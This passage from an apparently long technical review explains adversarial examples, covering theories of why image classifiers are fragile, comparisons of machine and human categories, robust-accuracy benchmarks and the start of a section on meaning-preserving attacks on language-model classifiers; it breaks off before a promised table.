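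These theorems assume random weights, which trained networks don't have. Training pushes the scores of training images away from zero, and it could push the boundary away from the images too. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled each digit image to a length of 28, for which the distance to the boundary in a random network would be about 1. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an input within a few units that the network classified differently. Training had apparently moved the boundary, but not far. Shamir and colleagues also found that a CIFAR-10 network's boundary was already close to the images before training. The fragility could therefore begin with the random weights, but these theorems can't explain why training fails to remove it.

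### A robust network that training passes over

When many settings of the weights fit the training data, gradient descent still favours some of them over others. Researchers call this preference its implicit bias. For two-layer networks of rectified linear units and the standard losses for two categories, earlier work had described the bias exactly. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, further training turns the weights θ towards a solution of the problem

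minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

or at least towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution. In other words, training looks for small weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

For a linear classifier, small weights mean a wide gap between the boundary and the data, so this bias should help robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that it can do the opposite in a network with two layers. In their simplest example, there are d training examples, each on its own axis at a distance of √d from the origin. Half have the label 1 and half have the label −1. Two networks fit them perfectly, each with one neuron per example. If z is the coordinate along an example's axis, the neurons compute

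first network: ReLU(2z/√d − 1)
second network: ReLU(z/√d)

and each network adds the outputs for the examples labelled 1 and subtracts the rest. In both networks, every neuron outputs 1 for its own example and 0 for all the others.

The second network has smaller weights, so it ranks higher under the criterion above. But each of its neurons is on the verge of switching on for every example but its own, because its input there is exactly zero. To attack an example labelled 1, we can add 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to examples labelled −1. Their neurons all respond a little, which lowers the score from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.8, for any d. In the first network, the neurons for other examples stay off until their coordinate has risen by √d/2. With 3,072 dimensions, the inputs have a length of about 55, and no perturbation shorter than 27.7 changes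 the first network's answer.

Vardi and colleagues proved that when the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, every network that meets the conditions has a short adversarial perturbation, even though a robust network exists. With m examples, the perturbation's length is of order √(d/m). The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by its label, so a single vector works against every example if we reverse its sign for one category. This vector depends only on the training data, so it also works against every network that training might reach. The theorem accounts for universal perturbations and transfer as well as fragility.

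The theorem's assumptions are far from practice. For random inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, it allows at most a few dozen training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. It also assumes that inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, which photographs are not, and its proof describes the limit of endless training. In simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions and far more examples than the theorem allows, a single small perturbation still reversed the answer for at least 92% of the training set. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But the labels in these simulations were random, so the networks could only memorise them, and training continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰.

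A later theorem removes some of these limits. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) assume that the data form clusters, each belonging to one of two categories. They prove that training leads to a network that classifies new examples well but changes its answer under perturbations much shorter than √d, although a network exists that resists perturbations of order √d. The result covers new examples as well as training examples, and it holds for arbitrarily large training sets and networks of any width. The cluster centres must still be nearly at right angles, and if the clusters are broad, there can be only about √d of them.

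### Averaging several features into one

What such a fragile network has learned is easiest to see with ten clusters. Suppose the centres of the first category's five clusters lie at a distance of 1 along axes 1 to 5, and those of the second category along axes 6 to 10. A network with only two neurons can separate the categories:

F(z) = ReLU(z₁ + … + z₅) − ReLU(z₆ + … + z₁₀)

Each neuron responds to the average of its category's centres. At the first centre, the score is 1. Lowering each of the first five coordinates by 0.1 and raising each of the other five by 0.1 brings each group's sum to 0.5 and the score to zero. This change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.32.

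The alternative is to give each cluster its own neuron and square the neurons' outputs before adding them up. Small responses then count for very little, since the square of 0.1 is 0.01. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the first coordinate to 0.5 and raises one coordinate of the other category to 0.5. Its length is 0.71, half the distance between the two centres, so no classifier can tolerate larger changes at both centres. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, calculated these distances for any number of clusters, K. The network that averages fails at 1/√K, which is 0.10 for 100 clusters, while the distance for the network that squares stays at 0.71. Both classify ordinary inputs almost perfectly if the clusters are tight.

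Min and Vidal conjectured that ordinary training finds the network that averages, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved it for a slightly different setting in *Feature Averaging*. The averaging comes from how gradient descent updates a neuron. If a neuron raises the score for the first category, each step adds to its weights a little of every first-category example that activates it and subtracts a little of every second-category example that does. The weights build up towards the sum of the first category's centres. Once that sum separates the categories, the loss is low and further training does little to divide the clusters among the neurons.

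This differs from Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, because here each cluster's feature is robust and only the combination of features is fragile. Li and colleagues suggest that deep networks may likewise combine many meaningful local features into one that predicts well but is easy to reverse.

Their proof assumes a two-layer network with very small starting weights and fixed output weights, and cluster centres exactly at right angles to one another. It also requires the number of dimensions to be at least on the order of the tenth power of the number of clusters, or about ten billion for ten clusters. A simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions gave the same result, so this requirement probably comes more from the method of proof than from the phenomenon itself.

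If averaging is the problem, labels for the individual clusters should help. Li and colleagues proved that training on cluster labels gives each cluster its own neurons and makes the network as robust as possible, up to a constant factor. To test this on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two groups and another on the original ten labels, then combined the second network's ten scores into a two-way answer. The network trained on ten labels was more robust on the two-group task. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2020), in *Choice of Representation Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found the same with CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories belong to broader groups. At every perturbation size they tried, a network trained on the detailed labels made fewer errors under attack than one trained on the groups.

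Detailed labels evidently aren't enough to make a network robust. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks train on all ten labels, yet their robust accuracy is still close to zero at the usual ℓ∞ budget. Each category may contain further unlabelled clusters, or averaging may explain only part of the fragility.

Changing the activation function is another way to discourage averaging. Min and Vidal raised each neuron's response to a power and corrected for the size of its weights, so that the neuron responds strongly only to inputs that closely match those weights. They conjectured that with a power of 3 or slightly more, training would find the individual clusters, and their simulations supported this. Two-layer networks with this activation were also much more robust on real datasets. The same training procedure can therefore produce a fragile or a robust boundary, depending on the activation.

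### Slow progress towards the best boundary

Even if the implicit bias does lead towards a robust network, training may not get there in a reasonable time. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1 on a line. The network computes

ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

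and the most robust boundary is at 0, halfway between the points. Late in training, the actual boundary is at

x = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, t. The boundary therefore approaches 0 at a rate of 1/ln(t). In about 10% of the runs that learned to classify both points, the numerator settled at 1 or more. Such a run would need more than 10⁴³ steps to come within 0.01 of the best boundary, because the denominator would have to reach about 100.

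This slow rate explains little about imperceptible perturbations. With a numerator of 1 and a step size of 0.05, the boundary would be only about 0.1 from the middle after a million steps, so the network would have roughly 90% of the best possible robustness. Image networks fall short of the best possible robustness by far more than 10%. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that the same slow dynamics could occur inside larger networks, but their proof doesn't cover larger networks.

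### How many examples robustness takes

Training could also miss a robust boundary because it has too few examples to locate one. Suppose each example has 3,072 numbers. In one category, each number has an average of either 1 or −1, following a hidden pattern, and the signs are reversed in the other category. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern in any single number. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label (1 or −1), averages the results, and uses the average as its weights.

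With a single training example, each weight is 1 or −1 plus noise five times as large. The noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up all 3,072 numbers, so it labels about 98% of new examples correctly. An attacker who changes each number by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise doesn't cancel in that sum, which is about four times as large as it would be with the correct weights, and accuracy falls to about 1%. With 25 training examples, the noise in each weight is only as large as the pattern, and accuracy under the same attack is above 99.9%.

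Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that for data of this kind, one example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, but that any learning method, not just the simple one, needs a number of examples for robust accuracy that grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions. Daniely and Schacham list this result among the few theoretical explanations of adversarial examples.

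Photographs don't consist of two fixed patterns plus independent noise, as this model assumes. Ordinary training becomes robust in the model when it has enough data, but the ordinary networks that Stutz and colleagues and Kindermans and Staats trained were still fragile with plenty of data. A shortage of data explains the limits of adversarial training better than it explains this fragility. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, adversarial training needed more images than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy.

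### Fitting wrong labels

Large datasets contain some wrong labels, and a large network can fit them. When it does, it gives the wrong answer in a small region around each mislabelled training example.

Sanyal and colleagues proved that such regions can ruin robustness without affecting ordinary accuracy. Their inputs are points on a line, close to whole numbers. The correct label depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number, and each training label is wrong with some fixed probability. One learner is limited to rules about binary digits. It can't fit the wrong labels, but its best-fitting rule is correct everywhere and stays correct under any change smaller than 1/4. A second learner builds its rule from intervals, so it can fit every label by placing a tiny interval around each mislabelled point. New points practically never fall into these intervals, so its test error is also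 zero. But with enough training data, every interval-based rule that fits all the labels fails on at least 10% of points under attack, however small the allowed change.

Mislabelled points become denser as the training set grows. If 1,000 training points fall in a stretch of length 0.5 and 1% are mislabelled, the nearest mislabelled point is on average about 0.025 away. More data of the same quality therefore makes this classifier less robust, the opposite of what happens with the hidden pattern of 1s and −1s.

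Density can't explain the fragility of image networks in the same way, because even a large training set is sparse in thousands of dimensions, and the nearest mislabelled photograph is usually far outside the budget. Wrong labels could make these networks fragile only if fitting them distorted the boundary over long distances. Nakkiran's black and white images suggest that this can happen, since a network that had fitted their wrong labels was fragile almost everywhere. Sanyal and colleagues offer label noise as only a partial explanation. It isn't a necessary cause, because the network trained on Kindermans and Staats's curve drawings was fragile even though the drawings had no wrong labels.

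### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. The Lipschitz constant of a network's score f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, so it measures how steeply the score can change. If the score is 1 at some image and the label changes where the score is 0, no perturbation shorter than 1/L can change the label. A small L therefore guarantees robustness. A large L doesn't prove fragility, because the score may be steep only in places far from any image.

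Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, from 2021, applies to a network with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions, including the noise in their labels. If inputs have a length of about 1, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

By concentration of measure, a function with a small L has almost the same value for nearly all inputs in high dimension, so it is very unlikely to match noisy labels. The chance that one fixed function matches n of them is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of these to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

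For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters, one for each training image, would have an L of at least 55. The Lipschitz constant could then guarantee robustness only to changes of up to 1/55 of an image's length, or about 0.5 for an image of medium brightness. Lowering the minimum L to 1 would take 154 million parameters, so fitting the data smoothly can take thousands of times as many parameters as just fitting it.

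Networks in common use are already fairly close to that size. A ResNet-50 has about 24 million parameters, for which the law gives an L of at least 2.5. That would allow a guarantee of up to 40% of an image's length, or about 11. Yet Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary of an ordinary ResNet-50 at less than 0.25 from nearly every image. The factors missing from the formula weaken the limit further, so the number of parameters doesn't explain why this boundary is so close.

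The law's assumptions also fit photographs poorly. It assumes label noise throughout the data, but most CIFAR-10 labels are clear. It also assumes that inputs spread out in all directions, roughly like points on a sphere, whereas natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. If we replace the 3,072 input dimensions with the 128 that Shamir and colleagues used for their estimate of the CIFAR-10 manifold, the limit for a ResNet-50 falls to about 0.5.

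A network can also be fragile even when it has more than enough parameters. Frei and colleagues point out that, under the law's assumptions, a network must be large to be smooth. But their own theorem about clustered data holds for networks of any width, which shows that being large isn't sufficient.

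## How machine categories compare with human ones

Measurements of the decision boundary near photographs cover only a tiny part of image space. To compare machine and human categories more broadly, researchers have collected images that a network confidently assigns to a category, and have also asked people to label images on which networks disagree.

### The images a network accepts as cats

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

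M = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to category c, and every pixel value of x lies between 0 and 1. To sample this set, they start from an image with random pixel values. They then raise the category's probability with a version of projected gradient descent that has no perturbation budget and only keeps pixel values in that range. The image counts as a sample once the network's confidence passes 90%.

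They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In a set with d dimensions, the second distance is at least μ times the first for a share μ⁻ᵈ of the samples. The second neighbour is at least 1% farther away for 82% of samples with 20 dimensions, but for only 0.7% with 500. This method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

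For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues applied both methods to photographs of the same categories.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio: network | Participation ratio: photographs | Neighbour estimate: network | Neighbour estimate: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
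| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

They call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction had ten distinguishable positions, 20 directions would allow 10²⁰ different images and 3,060 directions would allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. Samples from the ordinary networks look like static, so people would not recognise any category in them.

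CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text, turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and scores the match by their cosine similarity. A photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 against a vague phrase such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6, and their search still turned noise into images that passed it. The manifold for a phrase made of random letters was about as large as those for real phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom", and its samples looked like noise too.

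The size of these sets therefore has little to do with what a phrase means. CLIP's text and image encoders let a search reach almost any target from almost any starting noise. But ordinary photographs score only about 0.3, so a threshold of 0.6 excludes most of them. CLIP's manifold for "bedroom" contains images that match the phrase unnaturally well, rather than all the images CLIP would classify as bedrooms.

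The comparison is also incomplete on the human side. People recognise cats in drawings, in cartoons and under moderate noise, so the set of images they confidently call cats is larger than a collection of cat photographs. But people don't see cats in static, so a network that is more than 90% sure that static shows a cat disagrees with them about an enormous number of images, whatever the exact dimension of either set.

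### Does the size of these regions cause fragility?

Salvatore and colleagues propose that tiny changes fool neural networks because the networks' categories are much larger than human ones. If the region for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it. This explanation concerns a property of the network that training could change, whereas the concentration theorems concern how the data are spread.

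They illustrate it with a simple model. Suppose the manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-axes. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. The second term is the distance left to cover within the ellipsoid's own directions.

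For an image with 3,072 values, the squared distance is about 500 if d is small. It falls to about 50 when d is 3,072 in a simulation using an ellipsoid with half-axes between 6 and 30, chosen to match the estimated volume of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's manifold. The formula gives about 11 for the same case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, which is short compared with the 22.6 between two random images. But a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, and Paiton and colleagues found the boundary of an ordinary network within 0.25 of nearly every photograph. High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring the ellipsoid close enough to explain imperceptible perturbations.

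The model also predicts that lowering d from 250 to 20 would increase the distance by only about 4%, from 21.7 to 22.6. The most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined already have participation ratios of about 250, but they still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images.

The evidence from real networks is a correlation. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones tended to have manifolds of lower dimension, and the search had to travel farther from noise to reach them. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. ImageNet networks followed the same trend. In the most robust networks, a few samples looked like members of their category. Samples from one network with 71.07% robust accuracy included recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and these three categories had the network's lowest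 participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

However, robustness can improve a great deal before the dimension approaches that of photographs. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratios still ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and none of the samples were recognisable.

The sampling method could produce part of the correlation. Pure noise varies equally in all directions, so a million noise images would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the ordinary network's figure. The samples keep the noise's dimension if the search barely changes the noise, but if it moves far, they pick up shared patterns and the estimate falls. The two predictions Salvatore and colleagues tested, about dimension and distance, are then not independent.

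The starting point matters for the same reason. An ordinary network is often at least 95% confident about photographs, so a search that started from photographs of cats would usually stop at once. The participation ratio would then be about 10, even though the network and its manifold would be the same. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs of other categories, the distances were only slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets of distances were closely correlated. This supports their use of distances from noise, but the dimension estimates still depend on the starting point.

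Strictly speaking, every network's manifold, if non-empty, has as many dimensions as an image has values. This is because a network's confidence changes continuously, so every image above the 90% threshold is surrounded by others above it. The estimates describe how widely the samples spread, which also depends on how confident the network tends to be. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so the same threshold is harder for them to reach. Halving all of a network's scores before converting them to probabilities would shrink its manifold without changing any of its labels.

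Given these objections, large confident regions may cause fragility, or both may have a common cause. Testing this would require training networks to have smaller manifolds without using adversarial training, then measuring their robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the manifolds' dimension.

### Progress in robust accuracy

Adversarial training has improved slowly in recent years. In April 2026, a network from 2024 still ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, also ranks the 2024 network first.

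A modified version of the leading network had 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but other attacks lowered it to 73.10%. Another defence similarly fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each.

Robustness is harder to achieve when there are more categories. The best network for CIFAR-100 reaches 42.66% at the same budget. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-100 networks were on average 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, more than twice the gap on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the budget is smaller, the average gap was 8.5 points.

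The record holder on CIFAR-10 comes from a study of whether larger networks and more data could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images in CIFAR-10's style. They fitted the resulting losses with a formula that, for synthetic images of perfect quality, is

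L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose efficient combinations of N and D. One network that they trained this way beat the previous record by about one point with less than a third of the parameters.

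The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The best network in the study needed more than 10²¹, so the prediction extends almost a billionfold beyond the experiments. It also assumes the same training method and family of networks, and a better method could have a different limit. Still, it indicates that scale alone is an impractical way to close the gap.

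### Perturbed images that people also misjudge

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the missing 10% might be images that nobody could label correctly. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions.

The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions of the same images. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the perturbation had turned the image into a picture of something else, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

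Tramèr and colleagues showed that people relabel some digits within standard budgets, but for photographs the problem had seemed mostly hypothetical. In this experiment, it affected about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The perturbations came from attacks on a very robust network. Such a network ignores most noise-like patterns, so the attacks had to make changes that people can see. A weaker network would fail after much less meaningful changes to the same photographs.

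If people could correctly label every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks. But the two figures measure different things, because the attacks searched for each network's weaknesses, not people's. Attacks on a more robust network would produce different perturbations, which people might find harder or easier to label. The study also had only three human raters, all from the research team.

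Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the shortfall in robust accuracy, but people could still recognise the original category in most of the images that fooled the network.

### Images that divide robust networks

Robust accuracy measures how a network behaves on images close to natural photographs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks on images farther from them. They searched for images that any two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks would confidently place in different categories.

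Earlier searches of this kind had changed pixels directly. When both networks were robust, the resulting images often showed nothing that people could recognise. Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of 128 random numbers and a mixture of categories. They assigned one category to each of two classifiers and looked for generator inputs that gave a high value to

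log p₁(A | x) + log p₂(B | x)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities, A and B the assigned categories, and x the generated image. An evolutionary search tried 22 inputs at a time and moved towards the more successful ones. It needed only the classifiers' answers, so misleading gradients could not affect it.

Eight categories, including lion, golden retriever and race car, gave 56 ordered pairs. Each was combined with six pairs of classifiers, and three images for each combination made 1,008 in total. All contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous. Each of 60 participants saw 168 images, chose between the two categories for each one and rated their confidence, so every image received ten judgements.

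Each classifier agreed with individual participants 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched an individual's response 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers agreed with participants no more often on images that all ten participants labelled the same way.

Two classifiers give opposite answers to each image, so every participant agrees with exactly one of them. The average agreement over all four classifiers must therefore be about 50%, even if they are excellent. Individual classifiers can still score higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who judged images as one of the classifiers did, that classifier reached about 86% and the others' agreement fell. The informative result from the real experiment is that no classifier was much closer to people than the others.

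Networks that weren't used to make the images provide better evidence of a general gap between machine and human categories. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench. On average, these agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pairs of the networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, so the networks don't all share one set of categories that differs from the human one.

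Even this comparison favours people somewhat, because the search looked for images that networks disagree about, not ones that people disagree about. Networks with similar training may share weaknesses with the four used to shape the images. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people could also have blind spots, which are hard to find because nobody can run such a search on a person.

Among the 17 networks, robustness, measured as accuracy on attacked images, had no significant relationship with agreement with participants. In the original group, ResNet-101 was the least robust, with 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and Swin-L was the most robust, with 62.3%. Yet ResNet-101 agreed with people more often than Swin-L did on images designed to make other classifiers disagree. The networks also differ in design and training, so this comparison doesn't show that robustness reduces agreement.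 But the results make it unlikely that higher benchmark scores alone will bring agreement with people.

### How much the perturbations affect people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that perturbations that transfer well between networks also influence people who see the altered images only briefly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered photographs and chose between the true category and the one the attack targeted. The comparison images had the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its size but hardly affects networks. People made more errors with the upright perturbation, by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points.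 The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps, four times the usual limit, and it may have hidden useful details. With unlimited time, people who had to tell cats from dogs still made errors on 13.5% of the images, compared with 8.9% for the flipped version.

Later experiments used changes of 2 to 16 steps and set no time limit. Participants saw two altered images of one photograph side by side. In the most informative experiment, one perturbation pushed networks towards, for example, "cat", and the other towards "truck", while the photograph showed neither. Participants chose which image looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. The photograph's content couldn't determine the answer, since both images came from the same photograph. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted image couldn't determine it either, because the preferred answer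 depended on the question.

The 389 participants chose the version the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only two steps, they chose it 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time, a rate about 18 times as far from chance.

The effect on people is tiny and doesn't amount to misclassification. Participants who classified single altered images with no time limit made relatively few errors even at 16 steps, so the images remain adversarial examples.

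The results complicate the idea that people can't use non-robust features. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. On this view, they differ largely in how much weight they give these patterns. However, the correlations between people's and networks' preferences for individual images were only 0.13 to 0.29, so their sensitivities overlap only partly. When participants compared the two directly, perturbations from a vision transformer swayed them more than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, which may have made them easier for people to interpret.

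Studies of more obviously strange images have reached conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably anticipate the labels that networks give to static, collages and other fooling images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed only weakly with networks, and at close to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. It attributes the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. That objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' image pairs, because both images in a pair come from the same photograph and differ only in their small perturbations.

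### Robustness without agreement

A network that labelled every image as people do would have no adversarial examples, but a robust network can still disagree with people. Adversarial training directly guides a network only on images that differ slightly from photographs, and Reznik and colleagues' images fall outside that range.

Robustness and agreement with people are separate properties, but improving one can improve the other. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments with small images in which people tended to side with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes evidence that robust networks tend to have gradients that look meaningful to people, and that training a network directly to have such gradients can make it more robust. The second result suggests that matching human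 perception more closely can cause robustness as well as result from it. But among networks that are already robust, there is no sign so far that the more robust ones agree with people more.

The two goals can also conflict, because the benchmark penalises a network that agrees with people about one of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images.

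## What carries over to language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can raise a pixel value by one step in 255, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. For text, we therefore need new definitions of a small change and of the mismatch between the model's answers and the intended ones.

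### Changes that preserve meaning

Suppose a text has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 128,000. Replacing one token gives 20 × 127,999, or about 2.6 million, neighbouring texts, and replacing two gives about three trillion. No text lies between the original and its one-token neighbours, and most of those neighbours are nonsense or mean something else. Changing "now" to "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a text has changed.

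Two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). They propose that, depending on the attacker's purpose, an altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or not look altered. Most research on text relies on the first condition, so an "imperceptible" change there is one that preserves meaning.

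In text, the closest equivalent of an invisible change to an image is swapping a character for one that looks the same. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look alike but have different codes, so swapping them usually changes the tokens. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) explains that people can recognise a character by its shape, whereas most language systems have no built-in way to represent visual similarity. A swap that a reader can't see may therefore be as large a change for the model as any other substitution.

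### Equivalent inputs and equivalent answers

For text classification, the mismatch explanation needs only one change. If x′ ~ x means that two texts have the same meaning, an adversarial example for a correctly classified text x is a text x′ with

x′ ~ x, h(x′) = h(x) and f(x′) ≠ h(x′)

The second condition is still necessary because a label can depend on wording. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

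An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so no single label h(x) exists. The intended labelling becomes a demand that equivalent inputs get equivalent answers:

if x′ ~ x, then f(x′) ~ f(x)

A language model makes a consistency error when it gives different answers to two wordings of the same question, so each error is a pair of texts instead of a single one. Requiring consistency is weaker than requiring correctness, because a model that gave the same false answer to every wording would still be consistent. Someone also has to judge whether two answers are equivalent.

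Texts can also be more or less similar in meaning. *perturber* (2026), a service for rewording prompts, can translate a text into another language and back, which changes the text more when that language is more distant from the original. Repeatedly replacing words with near-synonyms can eventually change a text's meaning, much as a series of imperceptible changes can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7.

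Researchers also call prompts that defeat a model's safety training "adversarial", but these prompts often change the meaning of the input, so many are not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

### Early attacks on text classifiers

The first successful attacks on text classifiers looked almost as damaging as those on image networks. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) found the words that most influenced a classifier and replaced them with synonyms until its answer changed. They kept only versions that a second program rated as similar enough to the original. On film reviews averaging 20 words, changing 16.7% of the words, or about three per review, cut the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5%. On reviews averaging 215 words, changing 6.1% of the words cut it from 90.9% to 13.6%.

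An attacker who substitutes synonyms has many texts to choose from. If each of 20 tokens had only five acceptable substitutes, there would be 100 ways to swap a single token and 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible texts in total.

But many of the substitutions were not really synonyms. One attack turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". The average score was 3.28 for Jin and colleagues' attack and 2.70 for the attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which searches for substitutions with a genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues required greater similarity and checked the grammar, the success rate of Jin and colleagues' method fell from over 80% to under 20%.

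Some of the remaining examples are hard to dispute. For example, BERT classified a review that began "Skip the film" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" became "films". The mismatch therefore exists for text, but the early success rates greatly exaggerated how often a change that preserves meaning could expose it.

### Typing errors and paraphrase in newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary changes in wording affect newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading models of 2025. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without searching for the most damaging change to each one. A language model judged samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer them. Three experts also checked the riskiest kinds of alteration.

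The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks.

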